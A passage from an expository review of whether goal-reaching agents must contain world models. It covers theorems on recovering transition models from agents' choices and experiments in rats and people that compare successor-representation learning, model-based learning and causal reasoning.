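However, the agents were model-based, and each one planned with a transition model it had estimated from experience. The extraction procedure could not see that model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent is known to have one. It doesn't test the more interesting case of an agent that learned to reach many goals without anyone building a model into it.

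Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true in the sense that any general agent's policy must contain the information in a transition model, however the agent was trained. But they also say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model, for instance to plan, so the recoverable model may not be available to the agent when it makes decisions.

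### Short-sighted agents and single rewards

The theorem gives no useful result for goals of depth 1. A second theorem in the same paper, about agents whose goals must all be achieved immediately after their first action, shows that this is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a robot wants to be in the kitchen at the next step and must choose between two doors. It needs to know which door is more likely to lead there, but not whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

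In their proof, Richens and colleagues consider an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities, so observing even perfect short-sighted behaviour can't rule out any value for a particular transition probability. An observer can still learn how actions rank. For example, if they know that the robot is optimal and see it take the left door, they can infer that this door is at least as likely as any other to lead to the kitchen.

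According to Richens and colleagues, the good regulator theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby published the theorem in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The title suggests that even simple control requires a model, but Conant and Ashby count the policy itself as a model because it assigns an action to each state. The policy could assign the same action to every state. If a greenhouse stays at a steady temperature as long as the vent is open, a controller that always opens the vent would count as a model of the greenhouse. The newer theorem is more convincing because it recovers probabilities that can be used to predict what the environment will do.

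An agent that pursues one long-term reward falls between the short-sighted agent and the general one. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. In the paper's setup, an observer initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely, then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for the reward. With n states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state.

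The proof relies on a symmetry. If policy A is optimal in an environment, then swapping the effects of A's and B's actions in every state where they choose differently gives an environment where policy B is optimal. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of all environments, so learning which policy is optimal rules out every environment outside its share.

For 20 states and 5 actions, the observer gains about 46 bits, which is very little compared with the transition model's 1,900 independent probabilities. A policy that takes the same action everywhere also provides 46 bits if the observer knows that it is optimal. So we can learn something about the greenhouse from its controller, but only because we know that the controller works.

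Harwood and colleagues' calculation covers only optimal, memoryless agents that see the full state. It also measures what an agent's choices reveal, which can be much less than what the agent stores. For example, a learner with an exact successor representation for the same policy would store enough to determine the transition probabilities T^π, but its choices would reveal only those 46 bits.

### Random choices and average performance

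The original theorem assumes a deterministic agent, but many trained policies choose partly at random, which could hide an agent's ignorance. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise, and then does its best, succeeds half the time on every goal about the door. Since even the best possible robot can't succeed more than 100% of the time, the coin-tosser's failure rate on these goals is at most one half, although its choice of arm contains no information about the door.

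Cifuentes proves that this is the limit. If a random policy has a failure rate below one half, an observer can still recover the transition probabilities, with an error that shrinks as 1/√N for N attempts. The observer looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to choose one option than the other.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows random choices, and limits the failure rate, which Nayebi calls "normalised regret", on average across goals rather than for every goal. Choosing the worse option adds a lot of regret when the options are very different and little when they are similar, so an agent with low average regret must usually choose correctly except near the switch.

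To estimate the probability, the observer sums the agent's probability of choosing "more than k" over all k, subtracts 0.5 and divides by the number of attempts. This gives 0.65 again for a perfect robot at the first door, and 0.62 for a robot that chooses the worse option 10% of the time at every k.

Averaging over all transitions, Nayebi bounds the error by a sum of terms. One version of the bound is

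average error ≤ 1.73/√N + 1.5δ̄ + a term of order 1/N,

where δ̄ is the average regret. With 1,000 attempts and an average regret of 2%, the first two terms add up to about 0.085. The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, unlike anything in the original bound. This is the price of using an average, since an agent can have low average regret while knowing nothing about a few transitions.

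### When the agent cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent sees only part of the state. Cifuentes proves that the result for random policies still holds even if all states look the same to the agent, and calls this counterintuitive.

This is because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. An agent that can't tell where it is can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times. Only its first choice requires knowledge, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. The result therefore depends heavily on how the goals are defined.

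Nayebi bases goals on observations and takes the idea of a test from predictive state representations. The agent bets on whether certain observations will follow a given sequence of actions, and the actions are then carried out. Low average regret means the agent usually bets correctly on tests whose probabilities aren't close to one half.

But even an agent that bets perfectly may not reveal the probabilities. The best bet is heads whether a hidden coin comes up heads 60% or 90% of the time. To find the probability, the observer can let the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers betting on heads to a 55% lottery, but not to a 65% one, reveals that heads has a probability of about 0.6. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average regret. With ten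 lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 1%.

Nayebi also proves that if two histories end in the same observation but require opposite, confident bets, an agent that treats them alike must do badly after at least one of them. In the timer world, for example, the buzzer always sounds after "wait, lamp" but only 10% of the time after "press, lamp". Suppose an agent remembers only that the lamp is lit, and faces both histories equally often. Its best strategy is to always bet on the buzzer, which gives it no regret after the first history and 89% after the second, or 44% on average. An agent with lower average regret must remember something about what lit the lamp.

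### Agents that are good at only some things

It may be unrealistic to expect one failure rate to hold for all goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no imperfect agent can meet this requirement if goals can be arbitrarily deep. Suppose an agent without memory succeeds at some goal 95% as often as the best possible agent. If it must achieve that goal 14 times, returning to the starting point each time, its relative chance of success falls to 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. With 90 repetitions, it falls below 1%.

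The proof assumes that the agent approaches each repetition exactly as it approaches the single goal. This is plausible, but a goal-conditioned agent receives the whole sequence as a new goal and could handle it better. The argument is consistent with the original theorem, which applies at any fixed depth. But it makes the agent with δ = 0.99 at a depth of 10,001 seem less realistic, since small shortcomings would usually add up to a much higher failure rate.

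Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in N attempts. A perfect agent switches when P is (r + 1)/(N + 1), so its choices place P between two neighbouring points on an evenly spaced grid. If the failure rate δ on these goals is below one half, the error is at most

1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

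For P = 0.5, 50 attempts and δ = 0, the new bound is about 0.01, compared with 0.07 for the original. But only the first term of the new bound shrinks as N grows. With δ = 0.2, the new bound is 0.10 and the original is 0.08, so the new bound is better only for transitions that the agent handles almost perfectly.

A more basic limitation is that the certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input. It works out an interval from the agent's choices and certifies the transition if the interval contains the true value. The guarantee that the estimate is close to the truth follows almost directly from this check. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest getting the true value from a simulator or recorded data. They use it only to decide which transitions to certify, and calculate the estimate from the agent's choices alone. The algorithm can therefore audit an agent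 in a well-understood environment, but it can't discover how an unfamiliar one works.

They also prove that some outside check is necessary. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who assumed the agent was competent might recover that false model.

In one experiment, the agents planned routes through a maze with 625 states, using models they had estimated from limited experience. An agent consistently fetched a key and unlocked a door when the task depended on certified transitions, but moved erratically and often got stuck in loops when the task depended on transitions that had failed certification. This suggests that the certificates help predict where an agent will do well, although these agents, too, had explicit models.

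### Interventions, counterfactuals and causal graphs

A transition model gives the effects of the agent's actions, so it is at the second of Pearl's three levels, intervention. Nayebi shows that this interventional knowledge can be recovered when average regret is low, provided that choosing an action has the same effect as setting it from outside. A slight difference between the two effects adds to the error.

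In general, we cannot recover knowledge of counterfactuals from an agent's ability to reach goals. Nayebi's proof uses two models with a hidden fair coin, illustrated here with a lamp and two buttons. In the first model, the lamp lights on heads whichever button the agent presses. In the second, button 0 lights the lamp on heads and button 1 lights it on tails. Each button lights the lamp half the time in both models, so an agent can reach every goal equally well without knowing which model is correct. But if the agent presses button 0 and the lamp lights, button 1 would also have lit it in the first model but not in the second. In an environment without randomness, knowledge of counterfactuals is recoverable because the transition model specifies exactly what each action would have done.

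A transition model can also leave the causal graph undetermined. Suppose that a state has two parts, a red light X and a green light Y, and that pressing a button turns on both lights half the time and neither the rest of the time. In one device, the button turns on the red light at random, and the red light triggers the green one within the same time step. In the other, the green light comes first and triggers the red one. The transition model is the same for both, because any joint probability can be split up in either order:

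P(x′, y′|s, a) = P(x′|s, a) P(y′|x′, s, a) = P(y′|s, a) P(x′|y′, s, a).

If someone turns on the red light by hand, however, the green light always follows in the first device but is unaffected in the second. An agent that can only press the button never needs to know which device it has, however many goals it can reach. Richens and colleagues point out that almost all transition models are compatible with both X → Y and Y → X within a time step. They conclude that adapting to changes in the environment, as in the earlier theorem on distribution shifts, requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

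The limitation depends partly on how we describe the environment. Dividing time into shorter steps might reveal which light comes on first. Giving the agent a switch for the red light alone would also settle the causal question, because the transition model would then have to include the switch's effects. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge a goal-reaching agent must have.

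### Reusing one policy's predictions

None of these papers discusses the successor representation, but we can infer that an agent that keeps reusing the table M from one fixed policy doesn't meet the theorem's premise. Suppose both chains in the two-chain world lead back to the start, and the goal is to eventually reach state 7, which lies behind the exit from state 4 that the learner never took in training. The best policy is certain to reach state 7.

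The learner's table predicts no visits to state 7, so the learner will never get there if it breaks ties in favour of state 1. Its failure rate is then 1, and the theorem's bound becomes infinite. Adding a row for each action wouldn't solve the problem at the start, because those rows predict what happens if the learner returns to its old policy after the first action.

Goals such as "at most six times out of ten" are also difficult for the successor representation, which evaluates a policy by adding up a reward for each visit to a state. Whether another success is good or bad for such a goal depends on how many there have already been, so the learner would have to include this count in its state and learn a much larger table.

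Agents that store predictions for many policies, such as those with forward-backward representations, come closer to meeting the premise because they can change their policy to suit the goal. But Zheng and colleagues proved that a compressed representation must be badly wrong for some rewards, so it is doubtful that such an agent could guarantee one failure rate for every goal.

The theorem doesn't show that its premise is necessary, however, so an analyst may still be able to recover a transition model from the table of an agent that doesn't meet it.

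## Experiments with changed rewards and changed routes in people and rats

Psychologists cannot directly inspect what a rat or a person has stored, so they change the rewards or routes after learning and infer what was stored from the subject's mistakes.

For decades, experimenters usually changed the reward. In a devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing while the rat is away from the lever, for example by letting it eat its fill. If the rat presses less when it returns to the lever, before any press has delivered the unwanted food, it can't be relying only on a stored value for pressing.

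Researchers took this as a sign of planning with a model. But devaluation changes only the rewards, and a successor-representation (SR) learner can adjust by multiplying its old table M by the new rewards. Russek and colleagues make the same point about latent learning, in which an animal explores a maze before it contains food. They conclude that the SR could explain a good proportion of the behaviour usually attributed to models.

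Their argument also leads to a new interpretation of some well-known lesion results. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum, a region deep in the brain, stops rats from adjusting to a devalued reward. Damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum keeps rats sensitive to devaluation even after very long training. Neuroscientists generally assign the dorsomedial region to a model-based system. Russek and colleagues suggest that it could hold values computed from M, while its neighbour holds values learned directly from reward. Both regions could then use the same dopamine-driven learning rule on different inputs. This would help explain why dopamine, which most theories tie to model-free learning, also seems to be involved in more flexible choices.

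Devaluation could still separate the two kinds of learner if the route changed first. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), a proposal about behavioural therapy for autism, predicts that when a reward loses its appeal, an SR learner should immediately respond less in well-practised sequences but not in recently altered ones.

The evidence from changed routes was weaker. In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats on a roundabout path to food, then closed it and opened a fan of new corridors. According to *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments*, 19 of the 56 rats chose the corridor that pointed straight at the food, and later researchers have had difficulty reproducing the result. The maze also had a light above the food, so the rats may simply have walked towards it. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson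 (2018) put people in a virtual copy of the maze with no distinctive cue near the goal, and the participants did not pick the direct corridor. A new shortcut also tests more than a transition model. A model learned in the old corridors has no entries for the new ones, so the animal would also need some knowledge of geometry.

### Swapped rewards and swapped routes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, compared both kinds of change in the same people. Their first experiment has the structure of the two-chain world. Each game had two sequences of three pictures, which ended in different rewards. Participants made no choices along the way. They watched the pictures and, to keep them attentive, sorted each one as a face, a scene or an object. A game had three phases:

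1. Participants saw both sequences in full, then rated which starting picture led to more reward.
2. The sequences now began at the middle picture. In some games the two final rewards had changed places (reward revaluation). In others, each middle picture now led to the other sequence's ending (transition revaluation). In control games nothing changed.
3. Participants rated the two starting pictures again, without having seen either since the change.

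Both swaps reverse the values of the starting pictures by the same amount. A purely model-based learner should adjust equally to both, a model-free learner to neither, and an SR learner only to swapped rewards. Success after swapped rewards therefore doesn't distinguish a model-based learner from an SR learner, though *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers had traditionally treated success after either change as a mark of model-based learning.

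The analysis covered 58 people, each of whom played eight games with swapped rewards, eight with swapped routes and four controls. They changed their ratings more after swapped rewards than after swapped routes, and far more after swapped routes than in the control games. Dividing the reported t statistics by the square root of 58 gives standardised effect sizes of 0.38 for the first difference and 1.19 for the second. So people have the weakness that the SR predicts, but it is modest, and much of their adjustment to new routes is beyond a pure SR learner.

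A second experiment was designed partly to rule out the possibility that people simply find new routes harder to learn than new rewards. Eighty-eight people played an online game in which they moved through a castle, making two choices to reach one of three rooms with rewards. After 39 practice trips, they learned about a change over nine trips that never included the first room. They then made a single choice from the first room.

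This experiment added a third kind of change, policy revaluation, in which a room that had held the smallest reward now held the largest. As in reward revaluation, people had to learn a new reward. But M contained few or no visits to that room, because the participants had learned to go elsewhere. An SR learner should therefore fail, just as the learner in the two-chain world ignored the reward behind an exit it had never used.

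The policy change was about as hard as the route change. The odds that a participant switched to the better first choice were 2.2 times as high after a changed reward as after a changed route, and 1.9 times as high as after a changed policy. If people had been planning with a good model and were just slow to learn about routes, the policy change should have been as easy as the reward change. But people again did much better than a pure SR learner. Even after a changed route, the odds of switching were ten times those in the control condition.

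Momennejad and colleagues fitted an SR learner, a model-based learner and a hybrid that takes a weighted average of the two. Only the hybrid reproduced the results. Its fit to the first experiment is limited evidence, because it has two adjustable numbers, one for the scale of the ratings and one for the weight of the model-based part, and these can match any pair of average scores in which the score for swapped routes is smaller. The fit to the second experiment is stronger evidence, because two adjustable numbers had to account for four switching rates. The best evidence is that neither pure learner can produce the pattern, whatever its settings.

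People seem to use stored long-run predictions and also have some usable knowledge of single steps. The averages don't show how the two combine. Each person might blend them, or some people might plan while others rely on stored predictions. In the castle game, each participant made only one test choice per condition, which is too little data to distinguish these possibilities.

### Passing the route test with help

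Adjusting to changed routes doesn't require a planner separate from the SR, since the two repaired versions of the SR that Russek and colleagues proposed can also do it. SR-MB rebuilds M from one-step transitions before each decision, and SR-Dyna corrects M between decisions by replaying remembered moves. Their simulations also included Dyna-Q, an older method that uses replay to correct stored values without M.

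| Learner | Changed reward | Changed route | Changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR alone | passes | fails | fails |
| SR-MB | passes | passes | fails |
| SR-Dyna, enough replay | passes | passes | passes |
| SR-Dyna, too little replay | passes | fails | fails |
| Dyna-Q, enough replay | passes | passes | passes |
| Dyna-Q, too little replay | fails | fails | fails |
| Full model-based planner | passes | passes | passes |

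Results from the castle game count against SR-MB as a complete explanation. SR-MB should adapt to every changed route but never to a changed policy, whereas people adapted about equally well to both.

SR-Dyna is harder to tell apart from a full planner, because with enough replay it makes the same choices. Russek and colleagues propose limiting the time available for replay or for choice. If experimenters shorten the rest periods or fill them with a distracting task, both replay learners should do worse, but only SR-Dyna should still adapt to changed rewards. Time pressure at the moment of choice should hurt a planner, which does its computation then, but not SR-Dyna, which only looks up the answer.

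The evidence is mixed. In the picture experiment, people took longer to answer after swapped routes than after swapped rewards, which suggests that they did extra computation when choosing, though they might just have been less sure. But Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) argue in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* that people do some of this computation between decisions.

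Which of these explanations is right matters less for the question of what a learner knows, because a learner that passes with either repair has retained information about single steps. The repairs differ in whether the decision process uses that information directly or only later, through a corrected M.

### Rats, people and simulated agents in one maze

Animals make journeys much longer than three steps. For a larger test, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, built the Tartarus maze, a square of 100 tiles with a hidden goal that never moves. Nine rats ran on a real platform two metres across, where the goal tile supplied chocolate milk. Eighteen people navigated a virtual version for a cash bonus, and fog hid each missing tile until the person was right next to it.

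The rats and people first learned to find the goal on the complete square. The experimenters then removed tiles to block the direct route, and rearranged the gaps every ten trials until each subject had been through 25 layouts. A new layout could require a detour or open a shortcut. Within each layout, later starting points required more roundabout routes. Each trial lasted at most 45 seconds.

De Cothi and colleagues compared the paths of the rats and people with those of three programs: a model-free learner, an SR learner, and a planner that kept a map of the tiles it had encountered and searched it for the shortest route. They led each program along the path that a particular rat or person had taken and calculated, at every step, how likely the program would have been to make the same move.

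The SR learner best explained 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. Its total log-likelihood was higher than the planner's by 538 for people and 225 for rats. If these totals cover all 250 trials for every individual, the advantage is only about 0.1 per trial, which means the SR learner made a typical path 10 to 13% more probable than the planner did. Added up over all trials, this is overwhelming evidence for the SR learner over the planner, but the two made similar predictions about most individual journeys.

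The researchers also had the programs navigate on their own and compared their routes with those of the animals and people. The SR learner's routes were again the closest overall, but on the first five trials of each layout, people's routes were closer to the planner's. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that people may plan when a layout is new and switch to stored predictions, which take less computation, once they are doing well enough. This is plausible, but the step-by-step comparison favoured the SR learner from the beginning of each layout, so only the route comparison suggests that people switch.

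The maze is a weaker test of stored predictions than the picture experiment because the rats and people could keep practising. An SR learner gradually corrects its table as it walks around a new layout, and rats and people relearned in a similar way. The results don't show how either would have chosen from far away after seeing the change at one spot.

The planner never forgot a tile and always found the shortest route on its map. Rats and people plan less perfectly, which may partly explain why the planner matched their behavior less well. The study did not include a planner that forgets or a hybrid. It also left replay out of all the programs because replaying random samples would have made the likelihoods vary from run to run.

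Replay may well be important here. De Cothi and colleagues mention recordings from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular location. When experimenters blocked doorways in a four-room maze, the cells' map of the maze hardly changed. But other recordings suggest that the paths the hippocampus replays do follow a new layout. A brain could therefore hold an outdated map and still be able to correct it.

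### Latent learning and the way animals explore

Because an SR depends on the learner's policy, SR accounts of latent learning predict that how quickly an animal later finds food depends on how it explored the maze beforehand, and not just on which parts it saw.

Old experiments with rats fit this prediction. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, describe one by Karn and Munn. Some rats explored an empty maze on trials that ended when they reached the place where food would later appear. Others explored for as long, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they happened to be. Once the experimenters introduced food, the first group learned faster than the second, and the second learned faster than rats with no experience of the maze. Sutherland and Linggard tested rats in a pool of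 water with a hidden platform. Rats previously exposed to a platform in the wrong place were at first slower than newcomers, but soon overtook them.

Menezes and colleagues simulated these designs with a neural network that learns successor features. Each simulated animal had 50 trials without reward and then 50 with it, in a ten-by-ten grid or a copy of one of Tolman's mazes. They averaged the results over 30 runs. The groups ranked in broadly the same order as in the rat experiments. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped most. In one version of the task, a network whose exploration had ended at the wrong place was slower than one new to the environment for the first few trials, but then overtook it.

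Menezes and colleagues argue that the SR specifically explains the result, because a second program, Dyna-DQN, learned equally fast after every kind of exploration. Dyna-DQN uses replay to train a network that outputs values. They call it model-based but also say it failed to build a transition model during exploration, so it is a poor stand-in for an animal that learns a map and plans with it. A planner with an accurate map might also learn equally fast after every kind of exploration, but this comparison can't show whether it would.

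Another modelling choice may have produced part of the effect. In the designs where exploration ended at a fixed place, the network repeatedly replayed a move from that place to itself, to imitate the time that rats spend confined in the goal box. If γ is 0.9, a state that always leads back to itself counts as ten visits instead of one. The network therefore learned to predict many visits to the future goal before any reward had appeared there. Rats may learn something similar while they wait in the box, but the network failed to learn the task at all without this step, which makes the simulation less convincing.

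Experimenters sometimes put one-way doors in mazes to stop rats from retracing their steps. In the simulations, exploring a maze with the doors in place helped the SR network later solve it without them in under 500 steps, but did not help Dyna-DQN. As far as Menezes and colleagues know, the rat experiment on doors did not include this condition, so it could be a useful new test.

### Searching for paintings in a museum

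Stored predictions might also help people divide a large problem into parts. Wientjes and Holroyd (2024), in *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, had people guide visitors to paintings in a virtual museum. The museum had 15 rooms in three wings of five, but nobody told the participants about the wings or showed them a floor plan. Each room connected to four others. Participants moved by pressing one of two keys, each of which led to one of two rooms at random. Pressing one key repeatedly tended to take them to one of the other wings, and pressing the other key repeatedly tended to take them to the remaining wing. The next painting was always in a different wing. Of the 141 participants, 120 met the criteria for analysis.

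Only two of the 20 doorways out of a wing's rooms lead to another wing, so a visitor who picks doorways at random changes wings on about one step in ten. A one-step transition model for this visitor gives every neighbouring room a probability of 1/4, whichever wing it is in. A successor representation with a fairly high γ predicts many more visits to rooms in the same wing than to rooms in other wings, so a learner that stores this representation should be more surprised by a step into another wing than by a step within the same wing.

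Participants showed this surprise in their response times, taking about 35 milliseconds longer to respond after crossing between two wings than after moving within one, when neither wing contained the goal. Of the four statistical models that Wientjes and Holroyd compared, the SR model best accounted for response times. The comparison with the model-based alternative was somewhat uneven, because only the SR model included a term for surprise at the room itself. But the SR model also did better than a model that represented the wings explicitly and had its own term for crossing between them.

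However, a simple rule, "press the key that leads towards the goal's wing", predicted participants' choices better than either the SR or full planning. Each wing had a room where this rule gave the worse choice for a given goal. Participants usually followed the rule even there, but slightly less often than where it was right, so they also had some more detailed knowledge.

Wientjes and Holroyd propose that people learn an SR first and derive the wings from it. In support, they found that participants whose response times reflected the wings more strongly also planned better, earned more and reconstructed the layout of the museum more accurately from memory. But these are correlations, and people who paid more attention might have done better on every measure. The doorways also never changed, so the task didn't test whether participants could adapt to a new route.

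### Passing a revaluation test with the wrong causes

If someone adapted immediately to every changed reward, route and policy, without practice, this would be good evidence that they have a transition model, or memories that do the same job. It would not show that they know which variable causes which, because in all these tests a situation counts as a single state that leads to another.

In some cases, causal knowledge would even lower a learner's score. A person might watch the lamp and the buzzer in the timer world, where a hidden timer sets off both, and earn money whenever the buzzer sounds. An experimenter then carries out a transition revaluation by starting at the middle of the sequence, switching on the lamp by hand. The buzzer usually stays silent. If the person has a transition model with one state for "lamp lit", they conclude that the lamp no longer leads to the buzzer and expect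 less money from the next trial, which the usual scoring counts as a pass.

But the prediction is wrong, because the buzzer will still sound the next time the timer lights the lamp. Someone who understood that the timer was responsible would expect as much money as before, and the experimenter would record this as a failure to adapt. The conflict doesn't arise with the picture sequences, because the computer chose each next picture in the same way whether the sequence had begun at the start or in the middle. Participants could therefore do well without considering why one picture followed another.

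## Experiments on seeing, doing and finding the cause of a reward

Comparing what a learner expects after observing an event with what it expects after producing that event tests causal knowledge more directly than revaluation does. The learner first watches how several events go together, without acting on any of them. Later it either observes one of the events or produces it. A learner that knows the causes should sometimes expect different things in the two cases, as with the low barometer reading and the jammed needle.

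### Rats that hear a tone or produce it

Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, ran this test with 32 rats. For six days the rats experienced three kinds of trial, 24 of each in total. In the first, a ten-second light came before a tone. In the second, the same light came before sugar water. In the third, a noise and sugar water arrived together. (Some rats had a clicking sound in place of the light, and for half of them the tone and the noise swapped roles.)

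The researchers then put a lever in each cage. For some rats, every press turned on the tone. Each had a partner in the next cage that heard the tone at the same moments, but whose lever did nothing. The researchers counted how often each rat poked its nose into the feeder while the tone was on. They also ran the same comparison with the noise.

If the light causes both the tone and the food, a rat that hears the tone has reason to think that the light has just come on and that food is due. A rat that produced the tone itself has another explanation for it, and so has no reason to expect food. Similarly, we don't expect a visitor at the door after ringing our own doorbell. It shouldn't matter who produced the noise, provided the rats took the noise to be a direct cause of food.

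The results fitted this reasoning. Rats that produced the tone poked their noses into the feeder less than their partners did (p < 0.05), but with the noise there was no detectable difference. The evidence is thin, however. Only 23 rats remained in the analysis after equipment failures and the exclusion of rats that had not learned. The test of whether producing the sound had a larger effect with the tone than with the noise gave p = 0.05, which is at the usual threshold. Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that rats can predict the outcomes of interventions after passive learning, and that the associative theories of the time could not explain this.

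An SR learner would fail this test for two reasons. It doesn't take into account who produced the tone, and because food never followed the tone in training, the entry for tone and food in its table M would be practically zero. It would therefore ignore the feeder in both conditions. But the rats that only heard the tone visited the feeder about as much as those that heard the noise. To do this, they had to infer the light from the tone, and then food from the light.

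This step is also a problem for the causal explanation, because the tone and the food never occurred on the same trial. A causal network fitted to the frequencies of whole trials would predict no food after a tone. Blaisdell and colleagues assume that the rats combined the two pairings into one model, in which the light causes both events at once, and did not count the absence of one event as evidence against that model. This may be a sensible way to learn from separate experiences, but it is an extra assumption about how rats build models.

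### Paws on the lever

A simpler explanation is response competition, since a rat cannot press a lever and poke its nose into a feeder at the same time. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) argue in *"Causal reasoning" in rats* that this could account for the critical findings without any causal reasoning.

Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated the objection and gave two answers. First, rats that produced the noise still visited the feeder often, so it was physically possible to press the lever and then go to the feeder. Second, the partners, whose levers did nothing, pressed almost as often as the rats that controlled the tone (19 presses on average, compared with 21). The second answer is weak because the number of presses doesn't show where a rat was when the tone began. A rat that controlled the tone was always at the lever at that moment, whereas its partner could have been anywhere. The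 first answer is better, but the noise had accompanied food 24 times and the tone never had, so the noise may have drawn rats away from the lever more strongly.

A second experiment, with 40 rats, is a harder test of the competition account. Half of the rats again learned that the light led to the tone and to food. The other half learned a chain in which the tone led to the light and the light led to food. In a chain, the tone should lead to food whether the rat produces it or only hears it, so only rats with common-cause training should expect food less when they produce the tone themselves.

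While the tone was on, however, the rats that had produced it visited the feeder less after both kinds of training, with no detectable difference between the two, as response competition predicts. Causal reasoning predicts that producing the tone will reduce feeder visits after common-cause training but not after chain training. This pattern appeared only later, between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone had ended.

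The timing makes this later result hard to interpret. In the chain, food should arrive in that interval, since the light would fill the ten seconds before it. After common-cause training, food should arrive during the tone. Yet the rats that visited the feeder most in the later interval had received common-cause training and had only heard the tone. Blaisdell and colleagues write that it is unclear why the rats with chain training visited it less. In a further experiment, these rats went to the feeder more in that interval than rats for which the tone and the light had never been paired, which showed that they had learned the chain.

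Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012), in *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, revisited the comparison between common-cause and chain training. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Intervening to Learn About Effects of One's Actions*, cite this study and the work of Dwyer and colleagues as part of the evidence that causal-network theories, which have done well with people, have not carried over well to other animals.

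In 2008, Leising, Wong, Waldmann and Blaisdell tried to show that a rat's own actions have a special status by comparing tones that followed a lever press with tones that followed some other novel event. According to Bowers and Timberlake, their argument depends on the doubtful assumption that rats would take an unfamiliar event to be a cause of whatever came next. Citing Burgess and colleagues, they add that the results could also reflect how noticeable the different stimuli were.

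Part of the disagreement is over the burden of proof. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour*, appeal to Lloyd Morgan's canon, the rule that we should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain its behaviour. Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011), by contrast, note that psychologists have come to accept that a successful agent needs representations that mirror the causal structure of the world. The canon seems the better guide for these experiments, because the competing explanation is so ordinary and the effects are small, but it doesn't show that rats lack causal models.

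Other experiments test whether acting changes what a rat learns. Bowers and Timberlake gave pairs of rats the same sounds or lights and the same food, but only one rat in each pair could also produce the stimulus by touching a lever. In two of the three experiments, the stimulus came with food except when the rat produced it, which is good evidence that the stimulus doesn't cause the food. A rat that used this evidence should have approached the feeder differently from its partner, but the two differed in general activity and not in visits to the feeder. Theories of causal reasoning don't readily explain this result.

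Polack, McConnell and Miller (2013), in *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, found behaviour that looks like reasoning about consequences. Their rats could make a harmless sound by pressing a lever. After the sound had been paired with something unpleasant, the rats avoided pressing the lever, unless the unpleasant event had since become less unpleasant or the sound had occurred repeatedly without it. So the rats combined "pressing makes the sound" with "the sound brings something bad". Polack and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning can be based on associations. A transition model would also be enough to produce this behaviour, since nothing in the task confounded the sound and the unpleasant event.

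Experimenters can ask people questions directly instead of using levers. In four experiments published in 2005, Waldmann and Hagmayer had participants learn about a system only from observed cases, then asked them what to expect if someone merely observed an event in the system and what to expect if someone caused it. People gave different answers to the two questions. Their answers depended on both the causal structure and the strength of the causal links in the observed cases, although they had never seen an intervention. This is much clearer evidence than the rat experiments provide. But the instructions suggested a causal structure to the participants, so the results show that people can use a causal model but are weaker evidence that they can discover one by watching.

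### False links between parallel chains

Causal structure is harder to discover when several processes run at once. Storing a row of the SR for each feature of a state, instead of each whole state, is less wasteful and lets the learner apply what it learns about one feature to new combinations. But it also creates false links. Suppose feature A1 causes A2 and feature B1 causes B2. If A1 and B1 occur together, A2 and B2 follow together, so the learner also records that A1 leads to B2 and B1 leads to A2.

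To see how these errors grow, suppose each chain has two versions, so that A1 leads to A2, A3 and A4, while A1′ leads to A2′, A3′ and A4′, and likewise for B. Each trial runs one version of A alongside one version of B, with all combinations equally often. After A1, the learner always sees A2, but it also sees either B2 or B2′, each half the time, so half of the events it records as following A1 are false successors from chain B.

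To predict later steps, a temporal-difference learner relies on predictions it has already stored. It averages the rows of the features that come next, and those rows also contain false links. The table shows how the learner divides its prediction at each step after A1.

| Steps after A1 | Correct A feature | Wrong A feature | B features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
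| 3 | 31.25% | 18.75% | 50% |

The correct feature's lead over the wrong one halves with each step. Averaging over whole trials would avoid this, since A1′ and A3 never occur on the same trial. The halving compounds because the SR builds long predictions out of short ones, which also makes it easy to learn.

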